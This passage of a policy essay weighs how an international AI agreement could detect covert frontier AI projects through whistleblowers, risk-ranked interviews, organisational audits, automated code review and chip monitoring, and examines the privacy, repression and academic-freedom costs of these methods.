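Neither of Grimes's rates deserves much confidence. All three of his secrets came out, and his sample could not include secrets that were never exposed, so the true rate may be lower. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for well over a decade after the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, until a defector revealed its scale in 1989. His headcounts, however, make the estimate too low. For PRISM he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's whole staff, although far fewer can have known about the programme. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. The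 model also assumes that each person decides independently whether to leak, but the members of a team chosen for loyalty may all stay silent.

His result still suggests that, for an even chance of a report within a year, a reward programme would have to raise each person's chance of reporting to 3.4% in a team of twenty, which is thousands of times the lowest rate, and to 29% in a team of two.

Money might help persuade people to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Scher puts its payments since 2010 at over $2 billion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers were awarded $83 million. Someone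 who reports a secret state project risks much more than their career, so Scher suggests also offering asylum to their family.

A potential whistleblower also needs a safe way to talk. Baker and colleagues note that encrypted messages are little use to someone whose computer the state has compromised or whose desk is on camera. They propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the other side has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so nobody would stand out by staying to talk. Employees could also check their employer's declarations against what they know, so they could expose a lie without knowing about the violation it hides.

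Harack and colleagues consider an even more restrictive design, in which each visitor reports only a yes or no and officials see only the combined answers. They doubt that any design would defeat a determined state. Such a state could keep the secret from everyone who makes the visits, or threaten their relatives, and inspectors cannot prove that no threat was made. Harack and colleagues expect whistleblowing to work for academic research in open societies and assume that it will not work for militaries or secret government projects.

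Harack and his colleagues seem too pessimistic about large projects. A hidden data centre needs builders, suppliers, maintenance workers, accountants and lawyers as well as engineers, and a state cannot easily choose all of them for loyalty. But they may not be pessimistic enough about small projects. Two people with a pair of servers need no builders, and the seller has no reason to wonder what the servers are for. Wasil and his colleagues note that keeping an organisation small is itself a way to avoid whistleblowers.

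Intelligence agencies can look for teams that nobody reports. Scher considers them, along with whistleblowers, the most effective means against covert projects. Agencies can intercept messages, follow money or run sting operations in which an agent pretends to recruit researchers or rent out chips. But a sting works only if the project is still looking for people or hardware. An agency that finds something may also keep quiet to protect its source.

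### Why cheaper training does harm twice

As compute requirements fall, inspectors have more people to watch and fewer violators to find in each project. In the interview example, suppose requirements fall threefold a year for three years. On the best guesses about budgets and team sizes, a covered workforce of 50,000 would grow 1.4-fold a year to about 137,000, and a ten-person project would shrink to two people.

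| | Ten violators | Two violators |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 covered people | 68% | 20% |
| 137,000 covered people | 33% | 8% |

With the same 18,000 interviews, the chance of exposing the project falls from 68% to 8%. The smaller team accounts for more of this drop than the larger workforce does. Hiring enough inspectors to match the growth in the workforce would raise the chance to only 20%.

The first effect does not weaken whistleblowing, but the second applies in full, and AI agents could shrink teams further. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, which would give even a small human team many potential informers. They concede that people could remove this behaviour. A project using a downloaded model could do so without asking its developer.

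### Ranking people by risk

An inspectorate can focus its interviews on the people who matter most. In an essay by MIRI's governance team, the author's gut estimate is that algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current pace if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI. Checking that 500 named people are not doing forbidden research is manageable, and the 18,000 interviews would allow 36 a year with each of them.

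However, ranking helps only if violators are among the people ranked as high-risk. The hardest case in the first table has three violators among 500,000 people. Suppose the inspectors use 10,000 of their interviews to see each of 5,000 high-risk people twice, and the other 8,000 on everyone else. If all three violators are on the high-risk list, and each person's two interviews are independent, the chance of exposing at least one violator rises from 3% to 88%. If none of them is on the list, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

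Focusing interviews on people on a high-risk list looks like a good way to enforce a ban on frontier research, because few people can push the frontier forward. It works less well for a fixed capability, because as the required compute falls, more of the people who can reach that capability are newcomers with no record that would put them on the list. Some of the 8,000 interviews should therefore stay random, even though most of the random ones will turn up nothing.

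### Monitoring employers and reviewing their code

An inspectorate can also monitor organisations instead of individuals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. AI auditors could work the same way at a company such as OpenAI, checking that it sells existing models and does not develop better ones. At two per organisation, 200 auditors could cover 100 organisations, however many people each one employed.

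The cost then depends on the number of organisations, which can grow faster than the number of people. If compute requirements fall threefold a year and the agreement has to cover every organisation able to afford a given capability, the number covered would rise from 100 to about 1,400 after three years, based on the best guess about budgets. Auditors would have to concentrate on the largest organisations and use cheaper methods for the rest.

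Scher offers several cheaper options. Five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way, much as American executives certify their companies' accounts under threat of prosecution. Scher admits that these statements would not work against a highly competent adversary. Organisations could also register research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors to request. Registration mainly prevents accidents, but it also makes it harder for violators to plead ignorance later.

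For declared organisations, he thinks automated methods are best. An AI system would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only whether something looked like restricted research, so a company's secrets would mostly stay private. Covering another thousand programmers would take some computing time rather than dozens of extra staff, so of all the personnel methods, this one scales best as the workforce grows.

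Automated review has two weaknesses that more computing time won't fix. The system may be unreliable or somebody may trick it, and inspectors can't easily confirm that it has seen everything. Harack and colleagues raise the second objection to any automated monitoring of staff, because it is hard to prove that the information supplied is complete. Even a perfect reviewer would miss work that a programmer did on an unmonitored second laptop. Scher's answer is to have high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, which brings back much of the cost and intrusion that automation was supposed to avoid.

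These methods can stop a known company from doing forbidden work under cover of permitted work, but they don't reach teams outside the declared organisations. Detecting two people with a pair of servers depends on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

### Chips as the main check

Harack and his colleagues would put most of the effort into hardware. They argue that counting every cutting-edge AI chip is comparatively easy, while counting everyone who might know a fact is extremely difficult. Chips also have no right to privacy. However, they judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that violators could evade the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start almost at once, so they may matter most in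 an agreement's first years, when secret projects still need large teams.

The draft's list of approved training techniques would also restrict how a covert team could use its discoveries. MIRI's essay explains that a team might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but software would probably flag the unfamiliar code if the team ran it at scale in a monitored data centre. To avoid that monitoring, the team would need a large hidden cluster.

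Nobody knows how many chips would stay hidden, but the essay's author guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Even 10,000 would be enough for 625 clusters of sixteen chips, or for three simultaneous three-month runs of 10^25 FLOP each. The author expects the number to shrink as chips wear out. But if compute requirements fall tenfold a year, nine tenths of the hidden chips would have to fail each year just to keep the threat constant. The author also estimates that the proposed chip controls would block only about a third of algorithmic innovation.

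A combination of methods should do better than any one of them. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a violator has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1%. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent. A small team needs few chips, has few members to interview and has few people who might talk, so the same fall in compute weakens all three checks. Chip monitoring makes sense as the main check while a capability needs hundreds of chips. Below about sixteen chips, it is too weak for that role, and an agreement has to rely on several weak checks.

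### Privacy, repression and academic freedom

The draft exists in two versions. Both provide for monitoring researchers' employment, but *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds their "whereabouts". The version in the paper rightly drops the word. Knowing where a researcher is reveals little about what she is training, and a file of such information would be very useful to a secret police force. Harack and colleagues add that states may regard the homes and workplaces of key staff as security secrets, and that any system with full access to their activities would be an extraordinary target for spies.

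Scher accepts that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Proposed safeguards include interviews limited to agreed questions, confidential reports, and search warrants from an international judge whom the host country has accepted. Baker and his colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But a researcher who wants to report a secret government project needs protection from the home state, whose official is in the room. The private visits that Baker and his colleagues propose would protect that researcher better, and each side could still learn from its own employees afterwards whether the inspectors had asked improper questions.

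Harsh penalties create a similar conflict. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such a penalty would deter people from joining a project, but it would also give existing members a strong reason to keep quiet. Those members are the best witnesses to a small project, so a whistleblower programme would need to promise them immunity.

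Academic freedom would suffer even if nobody abused the system, because researchers in high-risk areas would have to submit results for review before publication, in a field where people often share code as they write it. The draft cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for restricting what researchers may teach or publish. That law made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment anyone produced it, including private citizens. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979, the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, which might have settled the question.

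Researchers could ask the technical body to redraw the boundaries of restricted research, but the same body that drew them would hear the request. An independent appeal would be a better safeguard, particularly because it is hard to predict where research will lead.

These objections get stronger as monitoring covers more people. People with security clearances agree to be watched in return for a job, and 5,000 frontier engineers could be offered a similar deal. If monitoring covered 500,000 people, most would not have agreed to it. Many would be included only because a skill they learned years ago had become enough to build something dangerous.
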